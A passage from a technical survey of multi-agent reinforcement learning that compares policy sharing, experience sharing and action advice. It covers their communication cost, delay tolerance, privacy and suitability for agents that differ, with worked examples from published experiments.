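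Now suppose that B earns its reward of 1 for returning to state 3 instead, and that it explored as far as state 6 without gaining anything there. Its table and advice now both point A away from A's goal. B's transitions show a reward of 0 for entering state 6, which is wrong for A, but their states and actions are still correct. If A knows its own reward rule, it can replace the 0 with a 1 and learn the whole route as before. It cannot correct B's Q-values in the same way, because each one combines many future rewards into a single number.

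Finally, suppose the task needs the agents to do different things. They share one corridor, both start in state 3, and each gets a reward of 1 only if they end up at opposite ends. Learning separately, A has settled on the left end and B on the right. Each agent's state records only its own position. If they exchange all their transitions, both will value going left and going right equally, at 0.81. Averaging their tables also produces a tie. If each agent then picks a direction at random, they go to the same end half the time, whereas they always succeeded before sharing. If B advises A to do what B would do, both go right and they fail every time.

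The transitions are misleading here because they leave out the partner's position, which the reward depended on. If the state includes both positions, A can learn from B's data that going right is rewarded when the partner is on the left, without unlearning its own role. Advice can also solve this, since an adviser can recommend an action it would not take itself. Agents trained with LeCTR learned to do this in a similar corridor, but an adviser that only names its own best action cannot.

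### Tan's bounds

Tan also asked what cooperation costs. For hunters that average their policies, he bounded the average amount of information that each one sends per step by

$$(N-1) \times P \times F$$

$N$ is the number of hunters, so each has $N-1$ partners to send to. $F$ is the frequency of exchange, such as 0.1 for once every ten steps. $P$ is the size of a policy in bits, which is the number of perceptual states times the number of actions times the bits per entry. An entry consists of a sensation (what the hunter sees), an action and a Q-value.

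For hunters that share episodes, the bound is

$$(N-1) \times E$$

where $E$ is the number of bits needed to record one sensation, one action and one reward. There is no $F$ because an episode contains each step once, no matter when the hunter sends it. Actual traffic is lower, since hunters send only the episodes that end in their own capture of the prey.

For two hunters with 26 states and 104 Q-values each, a sensation takes 5 bits and an action takes 2. If a Q-value takes 32 bits, each table entry takes 39 bits with its sensation and action, so $P = 104 \times 39 = 4{,}056$ bits. Averaging every 10, 50 or 200 steps, the intervals Tan tested, uses up to 406, 81 or 20 bits per step. Sharing an episode uses 8 bits per step, because the reward has only two possible values and so takes one bit. The two methods would use the same number of bits if the hunters averaged their policies once every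 507 steps. Doubling the number of states would roughly double $P$ but add only one bit to $E$.

Tan concluded that exchanging policies is plausible if they are small and the agents can find a suitable frequency for exchanging them. With two hunters, he found that sharing episodes took a comparable amount of communication to using a single policy.

Over a long training run, however, sharing policies can take less communication than sharing transitions, because a table stays the same size however much data the agent learned from, whereas the volume of transitions keeps growing. Salgia and Chi showed that in federated Q-learning, adding agents speeds up learning only if each agent sends at least about $|S||A|/(1-\gamma)$ bits in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, and their algorithm comes close to this minimum. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that is on the order of 10 bits per Q-value. With ten agents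 and a target error of 0.1, each agent needs on the order of 10,000 transitions per Q-value, and would have to send all of them if the agents pooled their raw data.

Pooling data has an advantage, though, because a single learner with all the data can control the upward bias of Q-learning through its learning rate, whereas agents with separate tables must merge them often enough to limit it, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

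### Counting bytes

The pole-balancing agents of Souza and colleagues use a network with 4 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and 2 outputs. Counting one constant per unit, the network has $4 \times 16 + 16 = 80$ weights in its first layer, $16 \times 8 + 8 = 136$ in the second and $8 \times 2 + 2 = 18$ in the third, or 234 in total. At four bytes each, sending the whole policy takes 936 bytes.

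A transition contains two states of four numbers each, an action and a reward, so it has ten numbers and takes 40 bytes. The batch of 128 transitions that an agent can receive from each partner after an episode therefore takes 5,120 bytes. In focused sharing, which halved the time these agents needed, the receiver also sends a request listing the cells it has rarely visited. With ten bins per variable and one bit per cell, the request adds 2,500 bytes.

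To get advice, the student sends its 16-byte state and the adviser returns a one-byte action, so each piece of advice takes about 17 bytes. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so advice at every step takes up to 3,400 bytes and 200 round trips. If the adviser can observe the student's state directly, the total falls to at most 200 bytes.

Experience sharing thus sends the most data here, and policy sharing sends less than a fifth as much. In general, a policy is the same size as

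$$n^* = \frac{W}{2d+2}$$

transitions, where $W$ is the number of weights, $d$ is the number of values that describe a state, and every number takes the same space. For the pole-balancing agents, $n^*$ is about 23 transitions. With a million weights and the same four-number state, it is 100,000.

Image observations reverse the order again. The standard Atari input is four grey screens of 84 by 84 pixels, which take 28,224 bytes at one byte per pixel. The table gives the amount of data sent in one exchange after each episode, or in advice at all 200 steps, with the same batch size and episode length as before.

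| Message | 234 weights, 4-number state | 1 million weights, 4-number state | 1 million weights, image state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sent once | 936 bytes | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| 128 transitions, sent once | 5,120 bytes | 5,120 bytes | 7.2 MB |
| Advice, 200 round trips | 3,400 bytes | 3,400 bytes | 5.6 MB |

Agents can send less data by not sending the same screen twice. Consecutive states overlap, so 128 transitions in a row contain only 132 different screens, which take 0.9 MB. Transitions picked from different parts of the buffer share almost no screens, and sending 128 of them with five screens each would take 4.5 MB. SUPER selects individual transitions, so with stacked images it saves less data than the fraction of transitions it sends would suggest. A student asking for advice needs 1.4 MB per episode if it sends only its newest screen.

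The number of agents also affects the comparison. In a group of ten, a server can average all the networks and send each agent one 936-byte network. It cannot average transitions, so an agent that takes a batch from each of its nine partners receives 46,080 bytes.

These differences explain why researchers disagree about which message takes less data to send. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), nearby agents with the same goal average their network weights because exchanging "entire historical experiences" can take a lot of data. An entire history is usually larger than the weights. Even Souza's agents, which have a tiny network, have buffers of up to 20,000 transitions, or 800,000 bytes. Sending a selection of transitions after each episode takes much less data.

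Large training systems show the opposite imbalance, with network copies using far more bandwidth than observations. In *SEED RL*, Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019) estimated the traffic between the actors and the central learner in a system like IMPALA. The actors sent 100,000 observations per second, each a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, and fetched a new 30 MB copy of the network for every 20 steps. The total was 148 GB per second, of which observations made up only 2 GB. Network copies and observations would use equal bandwidth only if an actor played about 1,450 steps with each copy.

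Espeholt and colleagues' system does not involve sharing between independent learners, but its messages are of the same kind. They kept the network in one place, so at every step the actor sends its observation and receives an action, as a student with constant advice would. This cut bandwidth by up to 99%, but each step had to wait for a reply, so they built a faster communication layer to reduce the delay.

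Policies for language models are even larger. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the time taken to send network weights between two computing clusters. A 15 GB model took 6.9 seconds over a 200-gigabit Ethernet link, and a 61 GB model took 29.6 seconds. A single exchange between a model and its environment usually carried a few kilobytes to a few megabytes.

Compression can make policy messages much smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weight changes in a training step disappear when the system rounds the weights to the 16-bit format it uses for computation, because the typical change is too small to alter the rounded value. Sending only the weights whose rounded values changed cut traffic by a factor of more than 100, and the receiver could still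 reconstruct the network exactly.

This works because the receiver already has the previous version of the same network. An independent learner has different weights, so it would have to store a copy of each sender's network and apply the changes to that copy.

### Few exchanges or many

The number and timing of messages often matter more than how much data they carry. With Focused sharing, a pole-balancing agent learns in 154 episodes on average, and its traffic over that time totals less than 1 MB of transitions, which almost any connection can carry. But if a round trip takes 0.05 seconds, 200 pieces of advice per episode add 10 seconds to each episode, while one batch of transitions adds 0.05 seconds.

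A real pole can't be paused while an agent waits for advice. In the usual simulation, each step represents 0.02 seconds, so advice that arrives 0.05 seconds late refers to a state the pole left two or three steps ago. Souza and colleagues object to advice partly because it requires instant communication. Each advice message also covers only one transition, while their agents communicate once per episode.

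Gao and colleagues found the same problem at a much larger scale. A language model can make hundreds or thousands of exchanges with its environment in one episode, so the accumulated delay determines the communication time, and a stable connection matters more than a fast one. At 0.05 seconds each, 1,000 exchanges would take 50 seconds, longer than sending the 61 GB model once.

Policy sharing also needs few exchanges, but they can't be too far apart. In the experiment by Woo and colleagues, 20 agents took 300 steps each. With visit-based weights, the error fell as the interval between averages grew from 1 to 50 steps, then rose again at 75 and 100 because the separate tables had become too noisy. With equal weights, the error rose steadily as the interval grew. An agent that receives an old policy also risks replacing its own newer estimates with poorer ones.

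Transitions from a separate copy of the task stay accurate however late they arrive, so if the connection fails, the sender can store them and send them later while the receiver keeps learning from its own data. Tolerance of delay is the more consistent advantage of experience sharing because it does not depend on the size of the neural network or the observations.

The advantage is weaker for agents that share an environment, because old transitions describe partners that have since changed. It is also weaker for methods that use importance weights. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) studies agents that can see the rewards and one another's actions only during communication rounds, when they read a common buffer. Between rounds, they reweight the old data to fit their current policies, and the weights become less reliable as the time since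 the last round grows.

In Xiong and Singh's method, the agents use their latest gradient at each communication round to predict the policies they will have over the next several updates, and they collect data with those predicted policies in advance. Xiong and Singh analysed this in potential games, where a single function measures how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$ rounds to find policies from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. An earlier algorithm with the same goal needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is about 32 rounds compared with a million. In Xiong and Singh's experiments, standard algorithms failed when they had to communicate as rarely as this method does.

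### What a message reveals

Experience sharing can also compromise privacy, because a transition records exactly what the sender saw, what it did and what happened next. If an agent serves one user of a website, as in Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's example, its transitions are a record of that user's behaviour. Ding and Pournaras favour exchanging summaries of what agents have learned, because the operators of small local networks in an electricity grid may be unwilling to reveal detailed operating data.

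Federated methods such as those in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) exchange only Q-tables or policies. Salgia and Chi say such methods have lower security and privacy risks.

Sharing value tables still carries some privacy risk. In the corridor, B's table has positive values only for states 3 to 5, so A can infer exactly where B has been. Averaging the tables of many agents on a server hides such details from the other agents but not from the server. Visit-based weighting makes averaging efficient but gives up some of the privacy that motivated averaging, because each agent also reports how often it took each action in each state. Adding random noise to the tables would hide more but make the values less accurate.

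Action advice reveals more about the student than about the adviser. The adviser reveals only one preferred action per message, but the student has to disclose its current state to ask for advice. In the method of da Silva and colleagues, the student broadcasts that state to all its teammates. A student that asks at every step reveals every state it visits, even though it never sends a transition.

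## Experience and advice tested on the same tasks

To find out which kind of message helps a learner more on a real task, researchers have to give the same learners experience in one run and advice in another. Message sizes and a seven-state corridor can't answer that question. Few researchers have made this comparison, and the fullest one is in Castagna and Dusparic's 2023 paper *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Castagna's 2025 thesis of the same title adds more tests and more detail about the method, EF-OnTL.

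### A temporary sender

EF-OnTL has no permanent teacher. Several agents learn at the same time, and at intervals one of them becomes the sender for the rest:

1. After every step, each agent estimates how unfamiliar the new transition is. It stores the transition in a transfer buffer with this estimate as a label, then trains its estimator on it.
2. After a fixed number of episodes, the agents choose a sender. One rule picks the agent with the lowest average label in its buffer, and the other picks the agent with the highest average reward in recent episodes.
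3. Every other agent runs the sender's transitions through its own estimator and compares the results with the labels.
4. Each receiver trains on a fixed number of the transitions, and all the agents go back to learning alone.

The comparison in the third step gives each transition $x$ a score:

$$\Delta(x) = u_{\text{receiver}}(x) - u_{\text{sender}}(x)$$

If the sender's label is 0.1 and the receiver's own estimate is 0.7, the score is 0.6. The receiver takes the transitions with the highest scores, because these are familiar to the sender but not to the receiver. Castagna and Dusparic also tried drawing at random from the transitions scoring above the median, and adding the receiver's TD error to the score.

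The estimator extends random network distillation, which measures unfamiliarity by how badly a trained network copies a fixed one. The usual input is the state alone. This is too coarse for agents that are still learning, because a predator may have stood in front of its prey a hundred times without ever trying to catch it. EF-OnTL therefore feeds both networks the whole transition, $x = (s, a, r, s')$:

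$$u(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(f_k(x) - g_k(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed network, $g$ is the trained one, and $m$ is the number of outputs each has (1,024 in the thesis). To test the estimator, Castagna and Dusparic had an agent repeat one action in the same state for 250 steps, switch to another for 25 steps and then return to the first. The estimate based on the state alone stayed flat. The new estimate jumped when the action changed and rose again, by less, when the agent switched back.

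Neither text discusses a side effect of when EF-OnTL labels transitions. An agent labels each transition before training its estimator on it, so the label is high the first time the agent reaches a goal. A receiver that has never reached the goal also has a high estimate, so the score is close to zero and the receiver probably skips the transition. SUPER would send it immediately, because it sends whatever surprised the sender most. EF-OnTL instead favours transitions the sender has already practised, so a lucky discovery spreads only after the sender has repeated it.

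### The advice it competed with

Castagna and Dusparic compared EF-OnTL with agents that shared nothing and with two forms of action advice.

In the first, OCMAS, learners advise one another. It is adapted from the earlier method that uses random network distillation to decide when to ask. At every step, each agent shows its state to its teammates. If it is more uncertain about that state than any of them, it asks for advice and follows the majority.

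The second, RCMP, comes from Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues. In RCMP, a student asks a trained teacher for advice when the heads of its own network disagree. Castagna and Dusparic replaced the single teacher with three trained agents that vote.

| Task in the tests by Castagna and Dusparic | Agents that share | Training episodes | EF-OnTL: exchanges | EF-OnTL: transitions used per exchange | OCMAS: advice limit | RCMP: advice limit |
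|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5 | 1,800 | 6 | 500 to 5,000 | 30,000 steps | 300 episodes |
| Team predator-prey | 4 | 8,000 | 17 | 500 to 5,000 | 85,000 steps | 6,000 episodes |
| Half Field Offense | 3 | 20,000 | about 44 | 100 | not tested | 10,000 steps |

The agents used a version of DQN in the first two tasks and an off-policy actor-critic method in the third, where actions have continuous parameters such as the speed of a kick. The results come from 20 runs each for the first two tasks and 10 for the third.

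### Cart-Pole

In Cart-Pole, each agent balanced its own pole, and all the methods performed about equally well. After about episode 1,400, EF-OnTL agents did slightly better than agents that learned alone, and the benefit generally grew with the number of transitions shared. At other times and with other settings, sharing somewhat reduced performance.

Using Focused sharing, Souza and colleagues halved the learning time on a similar pole-balancing task. Their agents exchanged transitions after every episode from the start, whereas EF-OnTL agents waited until episode 600 and then exchanged only every 200 episodes. Castagna and Dusparic delayed sharing so that the agents would first have enough experience to estimate their own uncertainty. They never varied the interval, so it is unclear how much this schedule reduced the benefit of sharing.

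Students with trained teachers did much better at first but then levelled off. The thesis suggests that teachers can limit their students this way, but its appendix points to a simpler cause. Five heads choosing between two actions can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, giving an uncertainty of 0, 0.2 or 0.3. The threshold was 0.25, so students asked for advice only when their heads split 3–2, and much of the advice stopped early.

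### Team predator-prey

In the second task, two teams of four predators competed on a 12-by-12 grid, each team trying to catch its own two prey. A predator saw only a 3-by-3 block in front of it. It earned 1 for catching its own team's prey. It lost 1 for catching the other team's prey, 0.5 for a failed attempt and 0.25 for standing still. Only one team could share.

EF-OnTL and OCMAS again performed similarly. The thesis reports that both improved slightly on learning alone in average reward, number of prey caught and share of games won. OCMAS had an effect within 100 episodes of the start of sharing, while EF-OnTL's effect built up gradually to about the same level. Shared transitions probably take longer to have an effect because they must first shift a learner's Q-values enough to change its choices.

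Students with trained teachers won about as often as agents that learned alone, but their average reward was lower. They had learned to attempt catches too often, so they lost points for misses and for catching the wrong prey. When the threshold for asking for advice was 0.01 instead of 0.02, students received guidance for longer and earned more reward until about episode 7,000, but they performed worse in the final tests.

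The best EF-OnTL setting used 500 transitions in each of 17 exchanges, or 8,500 per agent over training, compared with a limit of 85,000 pieces of advice for OCMAS. OCMAS agents also had to communicate at every step. Castagna and Dusparic conclude that EF-OnTL greatly reduces communication.

This is true of the number of exchanges but not clearly of the amount of data. A receiver can score transitions only after it gets them, and the thesis describes agents exchanging their entire transfer buffers, which hold up to 100,000 transitions in this task. A state is 27 numbers, so a full buffer contains about 3 million numbers even if it stores each state only once. Over 17 exchanges, each agent would send each teammate about 51 million numbers. An OCMAS agent that reports its state at each of up to 200 steps for 5,500 episodes sends at most about 30 million. Agents sharing buffers could send less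 by leaving out transitions they have sent before.

The comparison also slightly favours EF-OnTL, because Castagna and Dusparic tried 18 combinations of settings on this task and compared the best one with the other methods. Choosing randomly among above-median transitions generally did worst, and choosing those with the highest scores generally did best. Sharing more transitions helped in Cart-Pole but not on this task. The thesis suggests that a predator spends much of its time surrounded by empty cells, where every action leads to the same view, so a large batch contains many transitions from which an agent learns nothing.

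### Half Field Offense

The third task was simulated football, with three learning attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper run by a fixed program. Each attacker observed 95 numbers and chose to kick, move, dribble or intercept. If it chose to kick, move or dribble, it also chose a target location. Each attacker received a reward of 1 when the team scored, and there were no other positive rewards.

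In the last 5,000 episodes, attackers that shared experience through EF-OnTL scored on average more than twice as many goals as attackers that learned alone, and the thesis reports an advantage of up to 2.5 times. By the end, each attacker had trained on only about 4,400 transitions from its teammates. Castagna and Dusparic used a single setting, which they chose based on its results on the simpler tasks, so the advantage does not come from picking the best of many trials.

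Attackers with trained teachers were far ahead of EF-OnTL attackers early in training. They scored in roughly half of their test episodes from about episode 7,000 but improved little after that. The EF-OnTL attackers kept improving and had almost caught up by the end.

One group had three teacher agents that already knew the game, while the other had no help until episode 2,400. The 20,000 episodes do not include the teachers' training. The result therefore reflects the value of having an expert more than whether it is better to share actions or transitions. The thesis itself recommends advice when a good expert is available.

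Advice among learners would have been a fairer comparison, but Castagna and Dusparic left OCMAS out of this task because the attackers would have had to consult one another at every step. The thesis calculates that this would have taken up to 30 million messages, for three agents over 20,000 episodes of up to 500 steps each. That much communication is a real argument against this form of advice, but the omission means that experience sharing was not compared with another method of sharing among learners on the task where it helped most.

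AdHocTD produced a small gain in da Silva and colleagues' easier version of the game, but this gives only a rough idea of how such a competing method might have done, because their agents used a different learning algorithm and already scored in most episodes without advice.

### Ride-sharing

The thesis adds a fourth task, in which 200 simulated taxis served real ride requests from Manhattan. Four agents each learned a policy for one zone, and a taxi used the policy of the zone it was in. All three methods of sharing slightly reduced the number of requests served. EF-OnTL reduced it the least and advice from trained teachers reduced it the most, although the differences were small. In the other three tasks, all the agents that shared had the same job, but the taxi agents served different streets with different demand, so a good decision in one zone could be a poor one in another.

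### Experience and advice from a trained agent

The comparison with RCMP varies both the kind of message and the skill of the sender. An earlier experiment in Castagna's thesis comes closer to separating them, because both kinds of message came from trained agents. A single predator had to catch two prey on a 9-by-9 grid. In the experience condition, it first trained on transitions that a trained agent had recorded and labelled with its own uncertainty, then learned on its own. In the advice conditions, it learned from the start with a teacher that advised it at the beginning, corrected its mistakes, or answered less and less often and only when the student was more uncertain than the teacher.

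After training on 5,000 transitions, the new predator did better than one that learned alone, whichever limit Castagna set on their uncertainty. With 10,000, the gain was smaller, and under some limits the predator did no better or did worse. The most selective form of advice gave a large early lead over learning alone, but a predator trained on 5,000 transitions of the most confidently labelled kind reached a similar level in fewer episodes. That predator also did better than students whose teacher advised early or corrected mistakes.

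Experience from an expert can therefore compete with an expert's advice, at least on a small task. However, the thesis's counts of training episodes exclude the update steps on the recorded transitions, so the comparison favours experience if computation is limited. The test used an on-policy method, PPO, which Castagna replaced with off-policy learners for EF-OnTL.

### When shared experience did worse

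Ba and colleagues found a less favourable result for experience sharing when they tested their cautious form of advice against methods including Shared Experience Q-Learning, AdHocTD and independent Q-learners.

In the first task, miners could collect stones for a reward of 0.3 each or dig for gold. In the version with six miners, digging gave a reward of −1 per step for ten steps and then 30, a net gain of 20, whereas ten stones gave only 3. A miner that stopped digging after nine steps lost 9. Shared experience hardly helped. According to Ba and colleagues, this was because successful digs were rare, so the agents mostly received records of unsuccessful digging and of collecting stones.

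In the second task, four agents searched six red boxes for a treasure worth 15. Opening a box took two agents and reduced the team's reward by 2. Opening a single box therefore gained the team 0.5 on average, but five times out of six it lost 2. In the third task, some agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, while others picked the apples. Agents that shared all their experience failed completely in both tasks.

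Plain advice, in the form of AdHocTD, did not help much either, performing about as well as independent learning in the first two tasks. In the third, both methods' performance dipped midway through training because the agents kept switching between cleaning and picking, and the dip was deeper with advice. Ba and colleagues' method did best in all three tasks. It also used only 30–34% as much of its request budget as AdHocTD in the mining task and 8% as much in the cleaning task.

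These failures are consistent with the results of EF-OnTL because the two studies tested different kinds of experience sharing. Agents using Shared Experience Q-Learning share everything, which brought little or no benefit in SUPER's tests either. EF-OnTL agents trained on a few hundred chosen transitions every few hundred episodes, and Ba and colleagues did not test any method that selects transitions. In the cleaning task, pooled data probably also pushed the agents towards the same role, as it did in the corridor with opposite goals. Each result there is an average over only three to five runs.

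### Advice without a rival

More recent work on advice has not filled this gap. *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared a new advice method with AdHocTD, Ba and colleagues' method and two kinds of independent learner on StarCraft battles and simulated football, but not with any form of experience sharing.

In their method, agents learn a shared summary of the situation from their separate observations. A student gives more weight to teachers whose summary resembles its own, since they probably face a similar situation. Each teacher sends its probability for every action, not only its favourite, and the student combines these into a score for each action. If the student picks one of the lowest-scoring actions, it draws again. The scores also change its reward:

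$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \tau\,S_a$$

where $S_a$ is the score of the action the student took and $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect. If $S_a = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the student learns as if it had earned an extra 0.1. The teachers' opinion thus enters the student's Q-values directly, which brings the method closer to policy sharing than ordinary advice is.

Zu and colleagues report that their method learned faster and performed better overall than its rivals across five runs, and that AdHocTD often did poorly because students imitated their teachers too closely. As in Ba and colleagues' study, the improvement came from students treating advice more cautiously. None of these studies tests cautious advice against selected transitions with the same learners and no trained experts on either side, so we can't tell from them which is better to share.

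## Sharing between agents that differ

In most of the experiments so far, the agents that shared had the same sensors, actions and goals. Researchers disagree about what agents can usefully share when these differ. Tan restricted policy sharing to similar agents but thought that different ones could still exchange episodes. Souza and colleagues considered action advice easy to extend to agents that differ, but thought experience sharing required first checking that the agents were similar enough.

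Tan's example was hunters that can see different distances, while the work that Souza and colleagues cite is about machines that respond differently to the same action and agents whose surroundings behave differently. A record of a chase is still accurate for a hunter with better eyesight, but a record from a car with a strong engine shows the wrong results for a car with a weak one. Advice from the strong car may be poor too, but the weak car tries it and learns from what happens.

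Which message works best therefore depends on what differs:

| What differs | Policy sharing | Experience sharing | Action advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm or network | Weights cannot be averaged, but one network can imitate another | Works if the receiver can learn off-policy | Works |
| Observations | Receiver must translate its state for the sender's policy | Receiver must be able to work out what it would have observed | Adviser must understand the student's state |
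| Actions | Values may assume actions the receiver lacks | Receiver skips actions it lacks | Adviser must name an action the student has |
| Reward | Values reflect the sender's goal | Receiver can recompute the reward | Advice serves the adviser's goal |
| Role in the team | Blends the roles | Works if the state shows the role | Adviser must allow for the student's role |
| Response of the environment | Passes on values that are wrong for the receiver | Biases the receiver unless it discounts the data | May waste steps, but the student's own data stay correct |

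The main methods of experience sharing assume that agents don't differ in most of these ways. SEAC, SUPER and Focused sharing require agents to have the same observations and actions. SUPER also requires the environment to respond identically to all of them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call a game that meets both conditions "anonymous".

Action advice also has conditions. The framework of da Silva and colleagues allows agents to use different learning algorithms and internal representations, but it requires a function that translates the student's state into one the adviser understands. The student must also be able to take the advised action, and the agents must either receive the same team reward or be rewarded identically for the same observations and joint actions.

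### Different algorithms and networks

A transition contains nothing about how its sender learns, so a DQN agent can use data from an actor-critic agent. An actor-critic agent that receives data from a DQN agent and corrects with importance weights also needs the probability with which the sender chose each action. An $\epsilon$-greedy sender can supply it. For example, with two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sender takes its preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.

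Policies are harder to exchange because agents cannot average networks of different sizes and some agents have no Q-values to send. Distillation and advice avoid these problems.

### Different observations

Suppose one of Tan's hunters can see four cells in each direction and another only two. The short-sighted hunter can translate every step of an episode from the far-sighted one. A prey at (2, 1) stays at (2, 1), and a prey at (3, 1) becomes "no prey in sight". In the other direction, the far-sighted hunter can use only the steps in which the short-sighted one saw the prey, because otherwise the prey could be in any of the 56 cells that only the far-sighted hunter can see, or farther away.

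Tan did not test this case. His experiment with an expert sender mainly shows that novices can learn from an agent that behaves differently.

With advice, the translation goes the other way, from the student's observation to the adviser's. In the framework of da Silva and colleagues, if every agent sees the whole state, the adviser swaps its own features with the student's, without extra communication. If agents see only part of the state, the student sends its observations, and the adviser treats them as its own.

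Some observations cannot be translated between agents. In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) studied a small wheeled robot that had to keep moving around a room without getting too close to the walls or a pillar. The task was easy to learn with eight proximity sensors but much harder with only a camera. Eight distances don't determine a camera image, and working out distances from an image is what the camera robot has to learn.

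Their solution was to give the camera robot both kinds of reading during training. The robot learned from its images, while the finished policy of the first robot read the proximity sensors and helped it choose actions. The two robots had the same five actions, so their probabilities could be multiplied and rescaled:

$$p(a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{source}}(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{source}}(b \mid s)}$$

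Here $\pi$ is the student's policy and $\pi_{\text{source}}$ is the policy that advises it. Suppose there are two actions, and the student gives "forward" a probability of 0.6 while the source gives it 0.2. The combined probability is $0.12/(0.12+0.32)$, or 0.27, so the combined policy favors the other action, as the source does. If the student later raises its probability to 0.95, the combined probability rises to 0.83, so a confident student can override the source.

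Plisnier and colleagues compared this with training the student to imitate the mixed policy, and with doing both. All the comparisons used three runs each. Helping the student choose actions worked best, closely followed by doing both, and it greatly improved on learning from the camera alone. They reported results only from training, not from a separate test of the camera robot without the proximity sensors.

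Agents that differ can also learn a common description of what they are doing and use it to share skills. In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) trained such a description using skills that two simulated robot arms had both already learned. One arm could then use the description to learn a new skill from the other. This worked between arms with different numbers of links, and between an arm driven by motors at its joints and one driven by tendons. The method needs skills that both robots already have, so it cannot help two robots that have not yet learned any skills.

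### Different actions

Suppose a robot that can jump reaches a gap and jumps over it to a goal worth 1. A second robot can't jump and has to take a five-step detour from the edge to the same goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being at the edge is worth 1 to the first robot and $0.9^4 = 0.66$ to the second. Walking to the edge from one step away is therefore worth 0.9 to the first and 0.59 to the second.

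If the second robot copies the first one's Q-value for that step, it gets 0.9. This is too high, even though both robots can walk, because the value is based on a jump following. Sharing the transition avoids this error because it records only that walking led to the edge with no reward. The second robot then applies its own value for the edge. It has to skip the record of the jump, so it must find the end of the route by other means.

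Advice to jump would be useless to a student that cannot jump. An adviser that knows the student's actions could recommend the one it ranks highest among them, but its ranking may still be based on being able to jump later.

Researchers often allow only agents with the same actions to share. In *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*, Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) studied agents that pass tasks to their neighbours, so an agent with four neighbours has more actions than one with two. They compared only agents with the same number of neighbours and noted that other pairs would need a learned mapping between their tasks. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) deals with agents that have different actions and says that recent advances in policy distillation had not yet been applied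 to such agents.

### Different rewards and roles

As in the corridor example, a receiver that knows its own reward rule $r_i$ can replace the reward in a shared transition. Its TD error is then

$$\delta_i = r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)$$

Suppose one delivery robot earns 1 per delivery, and a second earns the same but loses 0.01 per unit of battery used. If the first robot completes a delivery with a step that uses five units, the second records a reward of 0.95 for that step. It can compute this reward only if the transition includes the battery level, which the first robot has no reason to record.

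Recomputing the reward also can't recover transitions that were never sent. SUPER's senders choose transitions by their own TD errors, which depend on their own rewards. A step that drains the battery may have a TD error near zero for the first robot, even though it is the step the second robot most needs. When rewards differ, the receiver should choose which transitions to learn from, or at least tell the sender which kinds it needs.

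The receiver cannot correct Q-values or advice in this way, so they remain useful only where the two goals call for the same behaviour, such as leaving a building before heading for different addresses.

Agents with the same body and reward may still need to play different roles. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that agents in an anonymous game can do well without all behaving alike. As in the corridor with opposite goals, their transitions are safe to share only if the state includes what distinguishes the roles.

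### Environments that respond differently

When the same action has different effects for two agents, a receiver that treats shared transitions as its own learns an average that may be right for neither. Verstraeten, Libin and Nowé (2019), in *Fleet Control using Coregionalized Gaussian Process Policy Iteration*, studied this problem in fleets of machines that differ slightly because of production errors or wear. They compared a machine that learned only from its own data, one that pooled the whole fleet's data, and one that weighted the other machines' data by how similar those machines were to it.

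Their machines learn a model of how their state changes and plan with it. For a state and action $x$, the model of the learning machine $t$ and that of each other machine $s$ are

$$f_t(x) = \sum_s w_s\,g_s(x) + \alpha_t\,l_t(x), \qquad f_s(x) = v_s\,g_s(x) + \alpha_s\,l_s(x)$$

The function $g_s$ is common to the two machines, and the functions $l_t$ and $l_s$ are private to each. All of them are Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model that predicts values at new points from known values nearby and also gives its uncertainty. The weights are estimated from the data. With a single other machine, the correlation between the two models is

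$$\frac{w\,v}{\sqrt{(w^2+\alpha_t^2)(v^2+\alpha_s^2)}}$$

If $w$ and $v$ are both 1 and both private weights are 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, and the other machine's data have a large influence. If $w = 0$, the correlation is zero and those data have no influence.

In the first test, on the Mountain Car task, the learner had 20 transitions of its own and 100 from each of two other cars, one with two-thirds of its engine power and the other with one-fifteenth. When it pooled all the data, the learner rarely reached the top, because the weakest car's data made the climb look impossible. Learning alone sometimes worked, but 20 transitions were often too few. Weighting the data by similarity worked consistently over 50 runs. Pooling also did worse than learning alone when the agents balanced poles of different masses.

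The third test used a simulated wind farm with eight rows of two turbines. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers its slowed air past the one behind, which can raise their total output. The learning row was new, while the generators in the other rows had lost 10% or 20% of their efficiency. Each row had 50 transitions. Pooling all 400 gave the worst result, close to the output from the current practice of pointing every turbine into the wind. Weighting the data brought the row close to the best possible output, while learning from the row's own data alone gave widely varying results.

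These tests suit the method in two ways. The machines differed in only one quantity, such as engine power, which fits the method's assumption that their responses are related linearly. The learner also knew the reward rule and worked from a fixed batch of random transitions, so the tests did not involve several agents learning at once.

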